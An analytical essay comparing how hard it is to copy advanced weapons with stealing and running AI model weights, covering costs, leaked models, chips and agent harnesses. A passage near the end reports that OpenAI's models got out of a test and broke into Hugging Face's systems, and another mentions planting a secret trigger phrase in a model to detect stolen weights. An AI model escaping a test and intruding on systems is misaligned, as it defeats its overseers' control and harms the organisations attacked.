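East Germany's spies collected information on everything from silk to microprocessors, but modern weapons may be harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that copying the most advanced weapons has become much more difficult since the late nineteenth century, and that theft is therefore worth less. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that copying was getting easier, because a country that is behind can use the leader's research without paying for it, and trade and the internet have made that research easier to get. Gilli and Gilli accept that these advantages help, but think the growing complexity of weapons has outweighed them.

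Andrea Gilli gave two reasons why advanced weapons are hard to copy in a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. The first is that an imitator now needs a much more advanced industrial and scientific base than it once did. The second is that much of the know-how is tacit and divided among very many people, so neither the blueprints nor a kidnapped chief engineer would be enough. When a country struggles to copy a weapon, the evidence often doesn't show whether the obstacle is industry or skill.

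His co-author, Mauro Gilli, listed common problems with stolen designs. They may be out of date, leave out details, or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. They may also not explain how to produce a material or fit the parts together. A tiny error in a turbine blade, a rubber seal or a line of software can destroy an aircraft. Even a perfect part can fail if it corrodes on contact with the part next to it. An aircraft can have hundreds of thousands of parts, so an imitator has an enormous number of possible mistakes to find.

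The B-29 already had about 105,000 parts, and Tupolev's engineers copied it in under two years, so the number of parts can't be the whole explanation. The bigger change is that the parts now depend more closely on one another. Tupolev could give his copy different engines and a different radio. On a stealth fighter, which is designed to be hard to detect by radar, a different engine or sensor may change the aircraft's shape, the heat it gives off and the millions of lines of software that connect its systems.

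To test their argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship with far more heavy guns than its predecessors, entered service in 1906, and Germany had its first comparable ship in 1909. The American F-22, the first stealth fighter of its generation, entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. They chose China partly because its huge foreign investment and trade, and its large-scale spying, both in person and by computer, should have made copying easy. Yet according to Mauro Gilli, China's most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests in 2019 for reasons its engineers could not work out, even though the country had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in ten years.

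China's delay of twelve years, compared with Germany's three, fits the argument, but the countries differed as well as the weapons. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries and had been building battleships for decades. China in 2005 still relied on Russia for its best fighters and their engines. Some of China's longer delay must be due to how far behind it started.

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objects to the choice of battleship. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he points out that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built their ships more slowly. Stealth depended on new research. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern equivalent of the Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If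 he is right, the contrast between Germany and China partly reflects a difference between two kinds of invention, either of which could appear in any period.

Farley also noted that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that this shows how little stealth has spread. They argued that technologies normally become easier to copy as they mature, yet hardly any other country had mastered stealth, even though the science behind it dates from the nineteenth century. This is a good reply to the suggestion that China was unusually slow, but it does not address the problem of comparing stealth with the Dreadnought. The debate continued in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the original article, where the political scientists Michael Horowitz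 and Shahryar Pasandideh responded and Gilli and Gilli replied.

Another common objection was that a determined government will find a way to copy a weapon. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a long time to learn however much a country wants them, and that Germany and the Soviet Union succeeded earlier because the technology of the time was simpler. The Soviet atomic bomb project supports his first point. Stalin was determined and could provide workers and money, but his engineers still had to shut down their first production reactor to fix it.

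### Copying a simple missile

The Soviet Union still copied some weapons quickly in the jet age. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots used a new American heat-seeking missile, the Sidewinder, against Chinese fighters. According to the usual account, one hit a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot landed with it stuck in his aircraft. China passed a Sidewinder to the Soviet Union, whose engineers had a copy, the K-13, in production about two years later.

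American engineers took about ten years to get the Sidewinder from first studies to service in 1956. The K-13's time ratio on Mansfield's scale was therefore about 0.2, far below the average for the commercial products he studied.

The Sidewinder was unusually easy to copy because its designers had kept it simple. It had only a couple of dozen moving parts, and a small team could take it apart and understand all of it. Soviet engineers also knew something about air-to-air missiles already, since their air force had a cruder one in service, but they still learned a lot from copying the Sidewinder. Gennady Sokolovsky, a leading Soviet missile engineer, later compared it to a university course in how to build missiles. Soviet agents still stole another Sidewinder from an air base in West Germany in 1967 and sent it to Moscow by air freight.

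The K-13 suggests that a weapon's own complexity protects it from being copied, whatever the period. Gilli and Gilli's argument is about the most advanced weapons, so one simple missile does not refute it. But the missile does limit what can be concluded from the argument about a country's military position, because simple weapons can matter a great deal.

In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier fears about cheap drones spreading quickly now looked "surreal", because drones were vulnerable and reliable ones were hard to build. Russia and Ukraine have since used millions of small drones against each other, many of them assembled from commercial parts. The United States has fielded an attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Gilli was probably right about large, sophisticated drones, but he underestimated what armies could do with simple ones.

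Gady raised a related objection, that China could use fairly cheap missiles against a $13 billion American aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli answered that the United States could use the same tactic against China, and that China was building its own carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggests it did not think missiles were enough.

### Chinese fighters since 2019

China's record since the article appeared is mixed, but it has improved faster than the article might have led readers to expect. The first J-20 fighters used Russian engines. By 2021 China was showing J-20s with a Chinese engine, the WS-10, and in 2023 observers reported that one had flown with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine its designers had always intended for it. China's C919 airliner, however, still depends on engines from a Franco-American company, and in 2025 the United States briefly suspended their export. An airliner's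 engine has to run cheaply for many thousands of hours between overhauls, so building one may take more accumulated experience than building a fighter engine.

China has a second stealth fighter, the J-35, with versions for the air force and for aircraft carriers. It looks a good deal like the American F-35, though it has two engines instead of one. Its development was slow. An early version flew in 2012, and China did not unveil the air force's version until November 2024. By comparison, the F-35 took about nine years from its first flight to its first operational squadron. But the J-35's manufacturer started work without a firm military order, so some of the delay came from a lack of customers.

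In December 2024 people in two Chinese cities photographed new tailless fighter prototypes, which outside analysts call the J-36 and J-50. The United States announced its next fighter, the F-47, the following March and planned to fly it by 2028, although it had secretly flown experimental aircraft for the programme by 2020. Photographs of a prototype reveal little about its sensors, engines or radar signature. Some analysts think the J-36, the larger aircraft, has three engines because China lacks engines powerful enough to fly it with two. But the Chinese designers had no finished American aircraft of this generation to copy, so they must have done much of the work themselves.

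None of this contradicts the main claim, because Gilli and Gilli never said that China could not catch up. Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might, with time and effort. But a theory that predicts slow, expensive progress fits almost any outcome short of rapid, cheap success. The summary of Gilli and Gilli's article makes a stronger claim, that imitation no longer saves time or money. This is easier to test, and the East German evidence and the K-13 both count against it as a general rule. Nobody knows how long China would have taken to build stealth fighters without any American examples or documents.

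The US Defense Department seems to have reached a similar middle position. In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, cites the department's 2021 judgement that China "stands at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". MITRE also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the limits on China's approach.

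### How much of this came from theft?

In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35. The most sensitive material was reportedly on computers with no internet connection. In 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a leaked document in which American intelligence blamed China and listed radar designs and engine drawings among the stolen data. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft. He had written in one message that the material would help China catch up rapidly with the United States.

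The theft is well established, but its effect on Chinese aircraft is not. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled its basic shape around the time of the F-35 thefts or earlier. The J-35's resemblance to the F-35 is also weak evidence, because anyone could photograph the F-35, and engineers trying to make an aircraft hard to detect by radar tend to arrive at similar shapes. The engines may be the best evidence. If the leaked document is accurate, China had stolen drawings of an advanced American engine, yet engines remained one of its worst problems in building aircraft for another decade. That fits the argument that drawings leave out the knowledge needed for manufacturing.

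Glitz and Meyersson could separate the effect of espionage from that of research because they had almost the entire record of what the spies supplied, and could compare sectors that received a lot with sectors that received little. Nobody outside China has a record like that, and there is no J-20 designed without stolen information to compare with the real one. China also bought Russian fighters and engines legally, sent many students abroad and greatly increased its own spending on research. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, conclude that foreign technology, and China's growing ability to absorb it, did more than anything else to revive the Chinese defence industry. But they count legal purchases and joint projects as well as theft, so even if they are right, the share due to theft is unknown.

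One of their case studies, the Spey, a British jet engine designed in the 1960s, shows how little a licence can help. China bought a licence to make the engine in 1975, with the drawings and the manufacturer's assistance, but did not approve a fully Chinese-made version until the early 2000s. China had no suitable aircraft for the engine for part of that time, and its government lost interest. Even so, the delay of more than twenty-five years was longer than one would expect from Teece's figures.

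The best official estimate of how much time military theft saves comes from a 1985 CIA assessment of the Soviet Union, described by Cheung and colleagues. Using secret Soviet documents, the CIA concluded that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western documents and hardware in the early 1980s. It judged that this could save up to two years on a project at an advanced stage and up to five years on one that had only just begun. The CIA was warning about the loss of Western technology at the time, so it had some reason to choose high figures, and because these figures are maximums, many projects may have saved very little. The estimate covers research and development, not production.

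Even if the CIA was right, the Soviet defence industry was falling further behind the West in those years. A country can save years on thousands of projects and still fall behind if its rival advances faster, or if its factories cannot make what its designers have learned about. Mauro Gilli sees the Soviet decline from the 1970s as a sign that weapons had become too complex for the Soviet method. The weak Soviet economy is at least as likely an explanation, and the two are hard to tell apart because a weak economy has the most trouble with complex products.

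### Hiring people who already know

People who have tacit knowledge can take it to a new employer, even if "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", as Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. American industrial spies understood this in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when they searched Britain for both new machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them.

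A recent Chinese project suggests how much such people can contribute. The most advanced computer chips, including those that run leading AI models, require machines that print tiny patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to export them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of one early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and had parts from older ASML machines. People familiar with the project told Reuters that reverse engineering the machines would have been almost impossible without the former employees.

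According to Reuters, the prototype could generate the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but its customers were not selling chips made with its machines until 2019. If the Chinese team meets either date, it will have taken three to five years to get from prototype to chips, compared with ASML's eighteen. The comparison is rough, because "prototype" is a loose term and ASML was also building a network of suppliers during that time. The Chinese team's main shortage was reportedly of precision optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Engineers who had worked at ASML would know what the mirrors had to do, but they would still need a factory able to make the mirrors.

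CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, has got further. It first legally acquired a large archive of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009. South Korean prosecutors say that it then recruited people from Samsung. In December 2025 they charged ten people, including former Samsung managers and researchers, over the transfer of a manufacturing process that Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing. They allege that one researcher copied out hundreds of steps of the process by hand, and that former Samsung staff at CXMT then adapted the process to CXMT's equipment. In 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce chips of this class.

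These were charges when the prosecutors announced them, and prosecutors have an interest in stressing the importance of what was taken. A Seoul court had already sentenced another former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025 for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT. CXMT also had billions of dollars to spend and its own engineers, so the recruits do not explain all of its progress. But if the allegations are true, they show why it is hard to treat documents and people as separate ways of transferring knowledge. The handwritten notes were explicit knowledge, which anyone could have copied, but CXMT's machines differed from Samsung's, so it also needed people who understood the process well enough to know which steps they could change.

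## What it takes to run a stolen model

According to the South Korean prosecutors, CXMT needed both Samsung's process and people who had worked with it. Someone who steals a trained AI model may not need people who have worked with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that the weight file of a leading model gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", meaning that the adversary can run the model, train it further for its own purposes and get useful work out of it without doing any research and development.

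Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with stolen algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, whose value depends heavily on what the recipient can already do. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, they suggest that absorptive capacity matters little for weights, so a weak thief gains almost as much as a strong one. That is a large claim, and the passage does not discuss what the recipient would have to supply. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, suggests more cautiously that in some cases, "though not all", a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

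### Skill in a file that copies exactly

Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on without the person who has it, because nobody can copy a brain. A trained model's skill at translating a letter or finding a mistake in a computer program isn't written down as instructions either, but it is stored in a file that someone can copy without understanding it.

The copy of the weights is also exact, unlike any copy of an aircraft. Soviet metalworkers could know what the B-29's alloys contained without knowing how to make them. Someone copying a weights file doesn't need to know how the numbers were produced, even though training may have taken months, because the copied numbers work just as the originals do. A computer can copy each number in a fraction of a second and check that every digit matches, so the copier doesn't have to worry about tolerances.

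The recipient of a weights file therefore avoids the manufacturing that a blueprint still requires, which was most of the work in both Soviet projects. Tupolev's team had to take a captured B-29 apart to copy it. If engineers could have copied the bomber as easily as a file, the Soviet air force could have had as many B-29s in 1944 as it could crew and fuel.

The qualification about crews and fuel matters for models too. A weights file does nothing until a computer performs the right calculation with it.

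### What the recipient has to supply

To run one copy of a large model, a recipient needs:

- the weights file, which for the largest models takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more;
- the architecture, which specifies the calculations that the computer performs with the weights and their order;
- the tokenizer, a table for splitting text into short pieces, called tokens, and giving each piece a number;
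- inference software, which loads the weights onto the chips, divides the work among them and handles users' requests;
- accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, with enough memory between them to hold all the weights;
- at least one engineer who can set all this up and fix it when it fails.

The architecture and tokenizer are tiny compared with the weights, but they have to be the ones the model was trained with. If a number stood for "cat" during training and a different tokenizer uses it for "tax", the output will be nonsense.

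When a developer publishes a model, everything on this list except the chips and the engineer is usually a free download. For example, vLLM's page *GLM-5.2* explains how to run one model with vLLM, a free and widely used inference program. Installing the software takes a few typed commands, and starting the model takes one more. The engineer needs some experience managing this kind of server. Experience with one large model helps in running others, so many companies employ people who have it, whereas even the United States never had many good nuclear weapons designers.

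### What one copy costs to run

The model on that page, GLM-5.2, is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen one. It is open-weight, meaning its developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has published the weights for anyone to download and run. NVIDIA gives the model's release date as 16 June 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua University, found an earlier model in the series comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were among the best closed models at the end of 2025. Developers tend to choose tests that suit their own models, but GLM-5.2 is at least in the same class as models a thief would have wanted a few months earlier.

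The memory that the weights take up is a simple product:

$$\text{memory} = N \times b$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, also called parameters, and $b$ is the number of bytes each one takes up. GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion weights, and the version that vLLM recommends uses roughly one byte for each, so the weights take up about 743 gigabytes. The model uses only about 39 billion weights for any one token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all of them have to be in memory.

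NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six of these chips could hold the 743 gigabytes of weights. Servers usually contain eight, with 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 385 gigabytes for working memory, mostly for keeping track of the text that the model is processing. According to vLLM, the model fits on one such server. Its exact size is a little uncertain. NVIDIA counts 753 billion weights, and a user's post on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, puts the file at about 893 gigabytes, which would still fit.

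In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business rented out servers with eight H200s for $47.76 an hour in most locations, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. That is about $1,150 a day, or $418,000 a year.

Training costs far more, though the published figures measure different things. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts estimate the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a leading closed model of 2025, cost $490 million.

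For GLM-5, we can make a rough estimate from its size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token of training text. GLM-5 had 40 billion active weights and 28.5 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (28.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}$$

An NVIDIA H100, a slightly older accelerator, peaks at about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. If it averaged 40 per cent of that, the training would take about 4.8 million chip-hours and cost $25 million at AWS's August price of $5.19 an hour. That estimate covers only the basic training, not failed experiments or the later rounds in which developers reward good answers.

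| Training run | Cost | Years of renting one GLM-5.2 server for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | $5.6 million | 13 |
| GLM-5, basic training (rough estimate) | $25 million | 60 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $490 million | 1,170 |

Even these figures understate what a thief avoids paying. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, which a thief would not have to repeat to run the finished model.

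Renting the server for a year costs less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, whereas copying the average product in Mansfield's study cost 65 per cent as much as creating it. This comparison overstates the thief's advantage, because Mansfield's imitators had to build factories and supply a market, while the rent covers only one server.

One server can still do a fair amount of work. vLLM also gives settings for the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under American export rules. With these settings, eight H20s can handle up to 16 requests at once. When there is only one request, they can produce about 70 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Very long documents need more memory. GLM-5.2 can take in about a million tokens at a time, but vLLM's recommended NVIDIA hardware for that full length is a server with newer chips.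 AWS was renting out such a server for $98.84 an hour.

Leading closed models may be much bigger than GLM-5.2, but their developers generally do not publish their sizes. A model with ten times as many weights would need about ten times the memory. Ten H200 servers would cost about $480 an hour, or $4.2 million a year. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government or a large company easily could. The yearly cost is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

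### Three leaked models

These calculations assume that a recipient can get the model to work. Outsiders have obtained weights without the developer's permission at least three times, and each time they were using the model within days.

NovelAI, a small company that sold AI story-writing, launched an image generator in early October 2022. A few days later, someone broke into its systems, and the model and much of the company's code appeared on the internet. Within a day or two, people were generating pictures with it on their own computers. At first, the pictures did not quite match NovelAI's, because the leaked model depended on some settings that ordinary image software did not use. Users chose a picture of a well-known anime character as a test and adjusted the settings until they could reproduce it exactly. They faced the same kind of problem as Tupolev's engineers, who had an original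 to copy but lacked some of the details that made it work, although the users could try again every few seconds at almost no cost.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people without Meta's approval were soon running them. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each of the model's roughly 7 billion weights in about half a byte, so by the formula above the model needed only about 3.5 gigabytes. A few days later, researchers at Stanford announced that they had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Their work suggests that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that a recipient can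 adapt a model, at least in simple ways, as well as run it.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. People who tested it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French AI company. About three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model. Outsiders had been using the model before they knew for certain who had made it. They could start so quickly because the file was in a format that llama.cpp, the software Gerganov had written for LLaMA, could read.

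The recipients of these models did not face the weeks or years of delay seen in the weapons cases, but their circumstances were favourable. NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, which was already public. LLaMA came with Meta's own code, and Mistral had made Miqu by training one of Meta's published models further. In each case, outsiders already knew most of the architecture. All three models were also small enough to run on one server or less, and none was the best of its kind when it leaked, except possibly NovelAI's for anime pictures.

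### Published models since 2025

More recent open-weight models are a better test of whether size makes a model hard to run, because some have hundreds of billions of weights. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It had 671 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest LLaMA of 2023. Within about ten days, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their customers. Both are among the most capable computing companies in the world, but they had not built R1 and did not need to understand how DeepSeek had trained it.

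Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in an emergency. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent, a model acting on its own through a series of steps, had broken into part of the company's systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

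The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, a month after its release. Hugging Face reports that AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, when this kind of work would usually take days. The company also kept the attackers' data and its own stolen passwords from leaving its systems. Zhipu's model therefore enabled a recipient on another continent to do difficult technical work without any of Zhipu's engineers going with it, which is close to what "immediate, deployable capability" would mean for a thief.

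Hugging Face is about as well prepared as a recipient could be, though. Its main business is sharing AI models, it had the chips, and its staff knew how to build the software that let the model work as an agent. A ministry or criminal gang with no such experience would take longer. It could hire people who had run other models, but it would not have the capability immediately if it first had to buy servers and recruit staff.

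The example also shows one way running a model differs from using it as a customer. A provider can refuse a customer's requests or close an account, but it can't control a copy on somebody else's machines in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a stolen closed model might operate without any of the developer's protections. It adds that thieves would lack the legal and commercial reasons companies have to be careful.

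### Where published models are a poor guide

Zhipu wanted outsiders to be able to run GLM-5.2 and worked to make this easy. A company that keeps its model private has no reason to write instructions for outsiders or to store the weights in a common format. Its inference code may work only with its own internal systems, and the architecture may include steps that nobody outside the company has seen.

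Hardware can also be a problem. The weights can move between chips, but the code that runs them efficiently often has to change. Developers also choose the shape of a model to suit particular chips. *GLM-5* reports that DeepSeek fitted one feature of DeepSeek-V3 to the H800, a chip NVIDIA made for China, and calls that choice inappropriate for other hardware. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's Ascend, and vLLM has ready-made settings for running GLM-5.2 on Ascend. Someone who stole a model built for Google's own chips would have to do similar work without the developer's help, or find some of Google's chips to run it on.

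Running a new model can be difficult even with the developer's cooperation. vLLM's programmers report that they had to fix a fault in a feature that speeds up GLM-5.2 by guessing several tokens ahead. Faults that make the answers worse are more serious, because they can be hard to notice. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in its systems had intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers since August. Finding the causes took weeks, even though Anthropic had the original code and the people who wrote it. A thief might run a model that seemed to work and never learn that its answers should have been better.

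This resembles the trouble with Fogbank, whose makers did not know that an impurity in the original material mattered. But a software engineer is in a much better position than the Fogbank engineers were, because a wrong guess about the architecture usually produces obvious nonsense within minutes and destroys nothing. The engineer can therefore try many possibilities in a day. If the developer also sells access to the model, the thief can send the same questions to the official service and compare the answers, much as NovelAI's users did with their test image. The thief can't do this with models that the developer keeps for internal use, which may be the most tempting to steal.

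The delay this would add is uncertain, because no public case involves a leading model with an unfamiliar architecture. A few weeks seems a reasonable guess for a team that already runs large models, or less if the thief also took the code. A team without that experience might need months, and its copy might work slowly or badly, though it would still be useful for many purposes. Use of a stolen model would therefore probably not be "immediate", but the delay would be very short compared with the 43 months between Stalin's order to copy the B-29 and the first deliveries.

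### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Two of the three leaks are easy to reconcile with this. Mistral had given Miqu to the customer whose employee leaked it, and Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, one of whom probably shared it. These people violated the terms of their access but did not break in to get the weights.

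NovelAI is harder to reconcile, because an intruder took its model and the company said so at the time. The report is about general-purpose AI and may not have counted a small company's image generator. It would be more exact to say that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading general-purpose model.

That still seems to be true in early December 2026. News coverage that month treated such a theft as something that might happen. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into the company's systems. This does not mean that an outsider had obtained their weights, even though people described the models as having "escaped".

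The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred. The United States knew at once that it had lost its B-29s, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might never notice the theft. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet and could use it on its own machines without outsiders knowing. Historians took more than seventy years to identify Oscar Seborer as one of the Los Alamos spies.

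There is better evidence about whether a capable government could steal the weights. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the reviews placed both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale that RAND researchers developed for protecting weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

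The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, agreed with them. She told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, or against sophisticated insiders. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the admission is probably stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings.

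Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do "a lot more" and should be required to. Rosen said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow the companies' research.

Stopping at level 3 leaves a gap, because the governments most likely to get past the present defences also tend to have the servers and engineers needed to run a stolen model. Those defences may be enough to keep out a criminal gang, which might struggle anyway to find ten servers and the engineers to run an unfamiliar model on them.

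## What limits the value of a stolen model

A government that gets a stolen model running still lacks the developer's chips, the software that guides the model through long tasks, and usually a better model that the developer is still training. It cannot copy the chips, but it can write the software if it has the skill, or download somebody else's. To match the better model, it must either steal again or wait for its own programme to catch up.

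### Chips

To estimate how many copies China could run, take vLLM's figure for GLM-5.2, which works out at two requests at once per H20 chip. Suppose that each AI agent always has one request in progress, and that a model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares two estimates of the country's AI computing capacity. One analyst counted chips and the other added up the work they do, and they arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the combined power of that many NVIDIA H100s). On the lower estimate, the agents would need these shares of China's capacity:

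| Agents working at once | Model the size of GLM-5.2 | Model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 19% |
| 10 million | 185% | 1,850% |

These shares are probably too high, because they count each H20 as a full H100 and because an operator who accepts slower answers can run more requests on each chip. Even so, a thousand agents would use a negligible part of China's capacity, while ten million might be more than the whole country could run.

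A thousand agents would be enough for many things a government might want to do in secret, such as searching intercepted documents or looking for weaknesses in a rival's software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Uses that involve a whole population, such as a public chatbot or an assistant for every office worker, need data centres. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, describes a new Chinese cluster of 100,000 accelerators that could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's present demand for AI output if it did nothing else, so China would need 10 to 20 such clusters to meet all of it.

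The United States has far more computing capacity than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, also puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. In September, a Chinese academician gave a much narrower gap, with 46 per cent of global capacity in the United States and 21 per cent in China (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*), but those figures seem to cover all computing, so they are less relevant to AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had a little under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which may have been more than all of China had.

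China cannot fix this shortage quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has eased the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, although the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

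Stolen weights are no use without chips to run them, a little like Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, which was no use until Kurchatov had fuel. But a country with a tenth of the chips it wants can still run a tenth of the copies, whereas a tenth of the fuel needed for a bomb is not enough to build one.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power, not a research lead of a few months. If so, a theft would remove the less important part of the American lead. But China already runs AI models on its chips, and it could replace them with a stolen model of similar size. It would run no more copies than before, but each would be better.

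The need to hide the theft may limit large-scale use of a stolen model more than the supply of chips does. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected of using stolen weights. A government that wanted to hide its theft would have to keep the model away from the public, and would then need fewer chips.

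### The harness

A language model on its own only produces text. When the model writes a command, software called the harness runs it, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats this until the task is finished. The harness also supplies standing instructions, shortens the record when it gets too long, and may hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code differ from older programming assistants because of their harnesses as well as their better models.

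A thief who took only the weights would need another harness, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model did far better in one harness than in another. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent of one set of programming tasks in a harness designed for programming and 12 per cent in a general-purpose one.

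More recent tests have mostly found smaller gaps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many runs to measure how much scores varied by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1 per cent of 391 programming tasks in Claude Code and 93.1 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a free harness that gives the model only one tool. On the 45 hardest tasks, it did at least as well in the free harnesses as in Anthropic's own. No harness was best for every model, and changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same test.

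Other studies have found similar results. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1 in the open-source harness OpenClaw and 69.8 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3 per cent of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7 per cent to the model and 32 per cent to the task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found little difference between harnesses on long AI research tasks, which are closer to what a government might want from a stolen model.

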